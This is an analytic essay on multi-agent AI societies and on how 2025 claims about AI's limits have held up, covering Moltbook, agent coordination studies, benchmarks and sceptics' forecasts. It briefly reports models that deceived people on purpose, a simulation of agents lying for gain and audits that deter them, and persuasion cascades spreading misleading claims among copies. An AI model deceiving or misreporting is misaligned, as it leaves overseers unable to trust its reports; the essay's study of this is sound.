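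The premise that social life supplies new data needs qualifications, many of which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues state themselves. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of useful strategies narrows as the players improve, so competition eventually produces little that is new. Social learning can undermine itself, because if inventing is hard and copying is easy, too many agents copy and there are soon fewer inventions worth copying. Cumulative culture has the strongest record, since it produced the text that LLMs learn from, but that culture was built by people. A society of models that trained on each other's writing might instead gradually lose its rarest ideas.

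No artificial system had achieved compounding innovation when they wrote, before the first reasoning models. They expect combining all these mechanisms to succeed where each has only partly succeeded. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the partial successes they cite, such as programs that play StarCraft II or the negotiation game Diplomacy, come from games with clear winners.

### Whether copies can supply variety

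Social life can generate new data only if the members differ, and the cheapest way to build a large AI society is to run many copies of one model. LLMs already tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. Suppose n agents estimate next year's sales, and their errors are equally large on average, with a correlation of r between any two agents. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging

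n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and 1,000 agents are worth 5.0. Even a million would not be worth more than five.

Copies of a model have identical weights but can still hold different information. If one has spent a month on a company's accounts and another has read its lawsuits, the company gains by combining what they have learned. The copies would probably still share blind spots when interpreting it.

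Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation. They note that agents in today's AI groups often specialise only through their prompts, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open question how far copies with different prompts can benefit from such diversity. In *AI Is Evolving*, the Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also say that size alone isn't enough. They see intelligence as fundamentally social and suggest that developing AI as many cooperating agents could make it more varied.

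### A society of two million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave researchers a chance to test size with very little organisation. In spring 2026, it had more than two million agents, which could post, comment and vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to look for collective intelligence. If fᵢ(x) is what member i achieves alone on task x, and g is what the group achieves, their condition is

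g > max fᵢ(x).

Suppose three engineers working alone would find four, six and seven faults in a design. If they find seven as a group, they have done better than their average member but haven't met the condition, which requires at least eight. Li and colleagues also require the group to do this without a predefined hierarchy or protocol.

Researchers created accounts that looked like ordinary members, posted tasks with known answers and left the discussion to the other agents. The hardest tasks came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Others needed only school arithmetic, but the necessary facts were in separate comments from different accounts. In the easiest task, agents had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

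| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer under 4 of the 35 posts with replies |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On the 35 questions that drew replies, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven, while the discussion as a whole produced the right answer on three. The gap is only a few questions, but about 77% of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

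Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed comments that gave an explicit answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models then did better on the 35 questions, one did equally well and five did worse.

These results mostly measure participation. Of the 12 comments that tried to solve an arithmetic problem, 11 were right, so the agents could combine scattered facts when they tried. They had no particular reason to try, and a person who posted 2,158 exam questions on a human social network might also get few replies. Li and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

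Their definition also excludes most of what makes human organisations work. A hospital wouldn't meet it, however many patients it cured, because it has a hierarchy and protocols. The test is therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, but it can't show what two million agents could do with suitable institutions.

A society could also shape its members without solving any problems. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examines this on Moltbook, defining AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that results from sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any drift or outside influence. Outside influence has to be ruled out because agents built on the same model may all start discussing a topic on the same day just from reading the same news. Showing that agents influence each other would require comparing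 agents that saw certain posts with similar agents that didn't. A behaviour would be a lasting norm only if newcomers also adopted it and kept it up after the agents that started it had left.

Conditions on Moltbook look unfavourable for norms to form. Li and colleagues found that discussions there were typically about one reply deep, even under popular posts, so agents had few chances to correct each other. In the counting task, most comments didn't follow a rule written in the post. But agents can pick up habits from posts they read without answering, so shallow discussions don't rule out influence.

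### Where chains of contributions become redundant

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, April 2026) is a study of agents that did have a reason to interact. The researchers gave groups of 8 to 512 agents shared work in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering, recorded over 1.5 million interactions, and traced each claim back to the earlier claims it built on. An agent could delegate part of a task, revise a claim, contradict it, or merge several claims into one.

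Claims that had already received responses attracted more. If xᵢ is the number of responses to claim i so far, the model gives the probability that an agent picks it next as

xᵢ^β / (sum of xⱼ^β over all claims).

Agents choose claims at random when β is 0, but when β is 1 they pick a claim with nine responses nine times as often as a claim with one. A small early lead can therefore become a large one. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of the participating agents did about 34% of the work. Venkatesh and Cui call such agents intellectual elites, but all the agents in a run used the same model, so their prominence probably came more from early attention than from ability.

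As groups grew, the agents opened new lines of work much faster than they combined them. The longest chains grew roughly in proportion to N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, and the largest merges in proportion to N^0.42. With 512 agents instead of 8, the longest chain is therefore about 34 times as long, but the largest merge combines only about six times as many claims. Venkatesh and Cui's measure of how much activity ended in a merge fell from 0.21 in small groups with short chains to 0.07 in the longest 1% of chains among 512 agents.

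Runs with moderate activity succeeded most often. Of the most active runs, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Venkatesh and Cui conclude that a growing share of the long chains consists of redundant exploration or unresolved conflict. For example, if 30 agents object to the same cost estimate, the thirtieth objection probably adds nothing, and someone still has to settle the figure.

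The difficulty of a task may instead cause both long disputes and failure. But Venkatesh and Cui report that success rose when their software triggered a merge whenever new branches got too far ahead, and rose most where the imbalance was greatest. The models they name, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, were old by 2026, and newer models may be better at merging.

### Better rules or better models

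If a group of agents fails, its developers can give it a better model or better rules. Han compared the two in August 2026, using puzzles built around four points where groups go wrong. Han also tested broken versions of the rules to see whether gains came from what the rules were meant to do or just from the extra steps.

Information may never reach the agent that needs it. In one puzzle with 12 possible answers, 16 cards each held a clue, and no worker had enough cards to solve it alone. The workers copied their clues into a shared table, and software checked each entry against the card. Three workers with two cards each found the answer 26% of the time. Four workers who together held all 16 cards always found it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full table beat a 70-billion-parameter model without it by 58 percentage points, with the same number of model calls.

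A group can also accept bad evidence. When several reports repeated the same false clue, a rule that checked them against the original records put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one. In another test with the same transcripts, checking the content of reports as well as their format raised accuracy by 50 points.

Shared records also have to stay current and honest. Rules for replacing outdated information brought only weak gains, and the gain was clear for just one of three models. For honesty, Han simulated agents that could profit from false reports. Such an agent has a reason to be honest if

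audit rate × chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying.

Suppose an agent gains 5 by lying, the penalty is 100 and the organisation audits 10% of reports. The penalty then deters lying if audits detect more than half of the lies in the reports they check. If audits detect none, even a penalty of a million has no effect. In Han's simulation, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, while penalties for violations that nobody could detect changed nothing. But when Llama and Mistral models did the reporting, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, so the simulation shows how enforcement can work but not that groups of LLMs need it.

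Finally, the group has to use its evidence well. In a test on questions that draw on several documents, a map of the links between documents found more of the relevant passages than a keyword search. A trained ranking model found more still, so a hand-written rule was unnecessary for this task. The better evidence didn't measurably improve the answers. With the same passages, the final model's accuracy was about 7 points lower when they were presented as a map than as an ordered list.

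Better models can make some rules redundant. In three kinds of puzzle, a model could work out from the raw records the information a rule would have provided. The rules gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 no additional benefit on these puzzles, but they helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal, though each comparison had only ten paired runs. Han concludes that institutions help when they fix a fault in how a group collects and uses information, and lose their advantage when a stronger model can do the same job directly.

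This is convincing for the puzzles, but Han built each one around a known fault and supplied the rule that fixed it. A real organisation has to find out what is wrong before it can choose a rule. It may also have several faults whose remedies conflict, such as when careful checking keeps records accurate but delays them.

### From an episode to an organisation

Large numbers of agents sometimes cooperate without anyone organising them. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined a common effort. The contrast with the silence on Moltbook suggests that a common purpose matters more than the number of agents.

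A lasting organisation has to outlast its first project and its first members. AI agents keep only what the harness stores between sessions, so an organisation of them in effect replaces its whole staff every session. Good records can make up for much of this turnover, as the shared repository did in Anthropic's compiler project.

But a person had to redesign the division of work in that project, and people chose the target of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. To do without such help, the agents in an organisation would need to notice when their rules no longer fit the work, agree on new ones and enforce them. They would also need a way to decide what to work on next. Outsiders dealing with the organisation would want to know who is responsible for its promises, just as suppliers do when they deal with a firm.

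The Relic system lets small teams do part of this by enforcing rules that the agents propose. Its largest teams had eight agents, so it is unclear whether hundreds of agents could maintain and revise shared rules for months. Disputes over the rules might turn into the long, unmerged chains that Venkatesh and Cui observed.

### Why collectives may scale

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that much larger collectives could work. They assume that each agent has the general abilities of a person and ask how such agents might together become a superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large human organisations.

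Human organisations need deep hierarchies partly because people communicate slowly. AI agents can exchange information much faster, and it may be easier for copies of one model to pursue the same goal. An AI head could in some sense talk to every employee. In the organisation of 1,000, the members at the bottom would be one link from the head instead of three, and the head would learn 80% of what they report rather than 51%. But the head would still have to merge the reports. If each of the 999 members sent 2,000 tokens, it would have to read about two million tokens per round and pick out the few that mattered.

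Genewein and colleagues suggest that auctions and prices could also coordinate vast numbers of agents without a central leader. If the price of computing time rises, for example, an agent will postpone less urgent work without needing to know who else wants the time or why.

They also describe how a collective might grow by reinvesting what it saves. If specialisation reduces the resources needed for each agent's work by 10%, the same budget supports 11% more agents, which allows further specialisation. Ten such rounds would make the collective 2.9 times as large. The growth would stop once coordinating additional specialists took more resources than it saved.

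The number of agents is unlikely to be the main constraint. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They cite an estimate that sustaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that the same money could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year.

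This makes a strong case that very large collectives will be affordable, but a weaker one that they will also be more intelligent, because that depends on how well they merge their work and how much their members differ. Genewein and colleagues suggest only that capability might grow in proportion to a collective's size, or faster. They also warn of persuasion cascades, in which a misleading claim spreads from agent to agent. In an organisation of copies, an argument that misleads one member is likely to mislead the others, so there may be no members left to object.

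## How claims about AI's limits have held up

Nobody can yet test whether very large collectives of agents would be as capable as Genewein and colleagues expect. Claims from 2025 about what AI can't do are easier to judge, because a year or more has passed since they were made. Some people claimed only that a model had failed a test or that current systems lacked an ability. Others claimed that the method used to build these systems could never produce the ability, or that lacking it would hold back something important, and these claims need far more evidence to support them.

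### Six limitations from 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made one of the more careful attempts to identify what stood between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive labour. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, lists eight indicators of progress on the limitations of AI as of September 2025. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in October 2025, describes six limitations and suggests what would count as progress on each. AISI set no numerical thresholds, so the verdicts below involve some judgement.

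| Limitation | What would show progress | Verdict, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Wins in competitions that no program can grade, such as essay prizes | Partly met |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks on METR's tests, and similar gains outside software | Met for software |
| Complex environments | Better results in field tests such as Project Vend | Partly met |
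| Reliability | Fewer errors in long chains of reasoning, fewer invented facts | Standing |
| Adaptability | Better use of context; models that update their own weights in real applications | Partly met |
| Original insight | More confirmed AI hypotheses; AI-written papers in top journals | Met in mathematics |

AISI lists strategy as an example of work that is hard to check, because results take a long time to appear and are difficult to trace to one decision. The closest thing to an essay prize is a persuasion study in which AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds, which Hackenburg and colleagues published nine months after the date of AISI's findings. But no jury awarded a prize, and a change of opinion after 14 minutes is much easier to measure than the quality of a strategy.

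AISI wrote that people still had an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but that this could change soon. It used METR's estimate that the length of software task a model can complete half the time doubles every seven months. GPT-5 managed 214 minutes in August 2025, so the estimate implied about seven hours by March 2026. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month and put it at 16 hours or more. AISI extrapolated that models would complete month-long tasks by 2030. If a month of work is 167 hours, a model starting from 16 hours would reach that length in spring 2028 if the doubling time is seven months, or in spring 2027 if it is four months, which is closer to recent estimates. METR can't confirm either projection yet because it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Nobody has shown that the trend holds as well outside software.

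The field tests that AISI cited were Project Vend, in which Claude ran a shop that lost money, and AI Village, where teams of agents attempt tasks such as raising money for charity. Vend's second phase, which Anthropic reported on two months later, went much better, though customers could still talk the agents into absurd deals.

Reliability has improved in absolute terms but remains a serious limitation. By Mineault and colleagues' figures, a model that completes half of 16-hour tasks still fails one in five tasks of about three hours, which is far too many for high-stakes work. AISI also cautioned that invented facts aren't always a sign that a model lacks an ability. Training can reward confident answers, and some models have deceived people on purpose.

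Agents have become better at learning on the job by keeping notes. In the Continual Learning Exam, however, their weights stayed fixed, and the best agent finished 28 of the 120 tasks. AISI considers it a stronger sign of progress when models adapt their own weights outside laboratory demonstrations, but that hasn't clearly happened.

Assessments of AI's capacity for original insight changed fastest. Most of the experts AISI interviewed agreed that the lack of it was a major shortcoming, but within about a year AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. This evidence covers only mathematics, where the proof checker Lean could confirm many of the results. In July 2026, the researchers who wrote two unpublished machine-learning papers still rejected the work agents had done on their research questions.

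AISI's list has held up fairly well, partly because AISI claimed little. It said that current systems lacked certain abilities needed to automate most cognitive labour, but left open whether more computing or new ideas would supply them. Agreement among its experts poorly predicted how long a limitation would last. AISI also mostly interviewed people who think that scaled-up LLMs could be enough, so its list may leave out obstacles that sceptics consider more serious.

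### The Illusion of Thinking

A group at Apple made a much stronger claim in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, concluded that reasoning models might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
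- In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, on puzzles of different sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. Ordinary LLMs matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the procedure for solving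 it.

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that makes a mistake on 0.27% of moves, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve 71% of puzzles with seven disks, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the first mistake should then come after about the same number of moves in puzzles of any size. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve.

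The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that models had cut their answers short to save space. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, and the final list of moves for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. He quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long", which supports his explanation for some of the failures.

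Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the procedure, which is unsurprising because many programming courses teach it. Shojaee and colleagues were asking whether the models could carry it out, and someone who knows how long division works can still make a mistake in a 200-digit example.

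His objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the Apple group had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible cases. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because a larger boat allows many more solutions.

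The unsolvable cases don't explain every failure. On the River Crossing puzzle with only three pairs, which is solvable, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by the fourth of 11 moves. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also consistently failed River Crossing puzzles of about that length. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, so the weakness was common among the models in the Apple study but not shared by all models.

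Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of long answers in the Tower of Hanoi by asking for a few moves at a time. Gemini's performance still deteriorated from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplied the procedure and labelled the disks at random so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses on nine kinds of puzzle, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview among the models tested.

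A harness can remove the limit without a better model. Five months after the Apple paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It had each model call make a single move and used voting to catch mistakes. A system that errs once in 1,000 moves has a 36% chance of finishing ten disks and almost no chance of finishing 20. If five copies voted on every move and erred independently at that rate, they would get all million moves right about 99% of the time.

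The models did fail, and models released months later still had trouble carrying out long procedures on their own. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is much weaker, because voting and small steps were enough to overcome the failures. The failures also matter less in practice where a model can write and run a program, and more for long work that no short program can do, such as keeping track of a negotiation with many parties. *LEAD* (2026) helps locate the fault by having models write down each move and the resulting position, which separates a bad choice of move from a mistake in recording the result.

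### FrontierMath and the forecasters

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model then solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after 14 months, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original tier had 50 problems, and Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if errors had made 42% of the original tier impossible to answer correctly, removing those problems would have raised a 5% score only to about 9%, so most of the rise must come from better systems.

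The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In its spring survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about that date, because scores may rise long before AI can take over a whole job.

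Optimists have made predictions that are harder to score. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possible as early as 2026. In September 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark predicted that AI would surpass Nobel laureates in many fields before 2027 or 2028 began. The proofs of 2026 would convince some readers that this has begun, but people chose the problems and often steered the work. Without an agreed test, neither prediction can clearly be shown wrong, which weakens a forecast of success as much as it weakens a claim of a limit.

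### Three sceptics

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still held in September 2026 that LLMs are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. He thinks machines need to learn how the world works from sources richer than text, such as video. One of his examples shows how quickly claims about a method's limits can fail. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, LLMs could answer questions of that sort. LeCun can reply that a correct sentence isn't the same as physical understanding, and his main claim doesn't depend on the example. But the example could be tested by questioning a model, while the main claim can be disproved only if an LLM reaches human-level intelligence.

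Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that he disputed that Astra is AGI. The evidence supports him more than a list of the benchmarks AI has beaten would suggest. LLMs solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles by writing programs, and agents on ARC-AGI-3 played better when they wrote the rules down as code. But the networks wrote those programs themselves, which is evidence against any version of his view that requires people to build the symbols in.

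Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models couldn't learn continually. He says the remaining problems will take years of work, but not that the method is hopeless. Neither the FrontierMath scores nor Astra's games refute his estimate, because it is compatible with very fast progress in mathematics and with most of the results on continual learning so far.

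### Successes that prove too little

A faulty benchmark can mislead about what a model can do. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Leaked problems make a model look better than it is, while faulty tests make it look worse. If the tests for all of the roughly 82 faulty problems rejected every correct solution, a model that hadn't seen the problems in training couldn't score above about 84%, and a higher score would be reason to suspect that it had seen some of them.

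Outsiders can't easily prove that a model was trained on the problems used to test it. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. The newer problems were presumably not harder, so the models may have been trained on the older ones.

Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions, and Claude Opus 5's smaller gains on Witness suggest that its improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was partly specific to that format. A sceptic who predicted failure on ARC-AGI-3 was wrong about the score but may have been partly right about AI's limits in exploration more generally.

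It is also a mistake to assume that AI will do well everywhere because it does well in fields where answers are easy to check. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by contributors to the International AI Safety Report, describes reasoning models' results in such fields as striking. Yet the report's 2026 edition still called AI's abilities "jagged", according to Computer Weekly, because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Inferring that AI must be able to run a company because it proved an old conjecture is the same kind of mistake as inferring that it can't reason because it failed a puzzle.

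People on both sides can also change the definition after seeing the result. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several definitions of AGI to the claim that systems of 2024 and 2025 qualified because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on a ladder of abilities, psychological tests or the speed of learning, and it could not be settled under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, but the disagreement follows fairly directly from what each definition measures. Aguilera Briones also asks who may revise a definition and who profits from the verdict, which are reasonable questions when a company announces that its own product qualifies as AGI.

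A fixed set of tests makes it harder to change the standard for AI after seeing the results, because any change requires publishing a new version. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems in ten areas taken from human intelligence testing, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. The total can still mislead, because it can hide a critical weakness like the one the tests found in long-term memory storage. If the areas count equally, a system with perfect scores in the other nine and zero in memory storage would get 90% but be unable to retain what it learns.

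### More code and more software

Whether the remaining gaps hold back real work is a separate question. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, everything else stays as slow as before, and releases become 1.3 times as frequent, then coding must have taken about 36% of the time needed for a release. This share is only illustrative, because the 2.8 comes from the highest estimate, a 180% increase. Delays in deciding what to build and agreeing on it with colleagues would fit the view that AI lacks creative and social abilities, but the rest of the work also includes waiting for security reviews and fixing code that the AI got wrong, which wouldn't support that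 view.

The figures may also measure the wrong things. An agent can produce far more code for the same feature, and developers may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Some of the new programs may be tools that people make for themselves and never publish. Downloads depend on how much time users have, which hasn't increased. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow individual features from the first request to use and record where each one is delayed.

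AI's performance on research tasks shows a similar gap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though general capability scores kept rising. The newer models could still lack the judgement that research requires, or the remaining tasks could be unusually hard or demand complete success, which hides partial progress. The harness may also have suited every model equally badly. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. Both findings are consistent with a bottleneck, but neither shows which ability is missing.

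The use of AI can lag behind its abilities. AISI expects that systems able to automate most cognitive labour may exist for some time before firms widely use them to do so. Weak economic results in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI lacks an ability, and firms may not yet be benefiting from systems that do well on benchmarks.

### What a claim of a limit has to state

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains what a change in each indicator of AI progress would mean, and warns against treating indicators as automatic tripwires. People who make claims about AI's limits likewise need to specify what a result would mean before it comes in.

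The claim that AI can't learn on the job is almost impossible to test as stated. A better version would be that by the end of 2027, no agent with fixed weights will complete half of the Continual Learning Exam's 120 tasks with up to two submissions per level. The best result so far is 23.3%, so this version could easily turn out to be wrong. The test should allow any general-purpose harness but none built for the exam, set a budget, and use fresh tasks if the current ones leak. Competent newcomers to the jobs should also take the exam, because a limit that people share is weak evidence of what AI lacks.

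The claim also needs a reason, for instance that notes can store facts and procedures but not skill. Researchers can then use the reason to make other predictions. If this one is right, resetting an agent's notes should do little harm to its performance on tasks that depend on skill, and an agent that updates its weights should do better on those tasks than one that only takes notes. If an agent with fixed weights passes anyway, the person who made the claim should give up the reason along with the number rather than look for a harder exam.

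To show that the limit matters, people who make that claim would have to measure the share of a project's working time spent teaching agents things they have already been told. Removing the limit entirely would shorten the project by about 2% if that share is 2%, and by about 40% if it is 40%.
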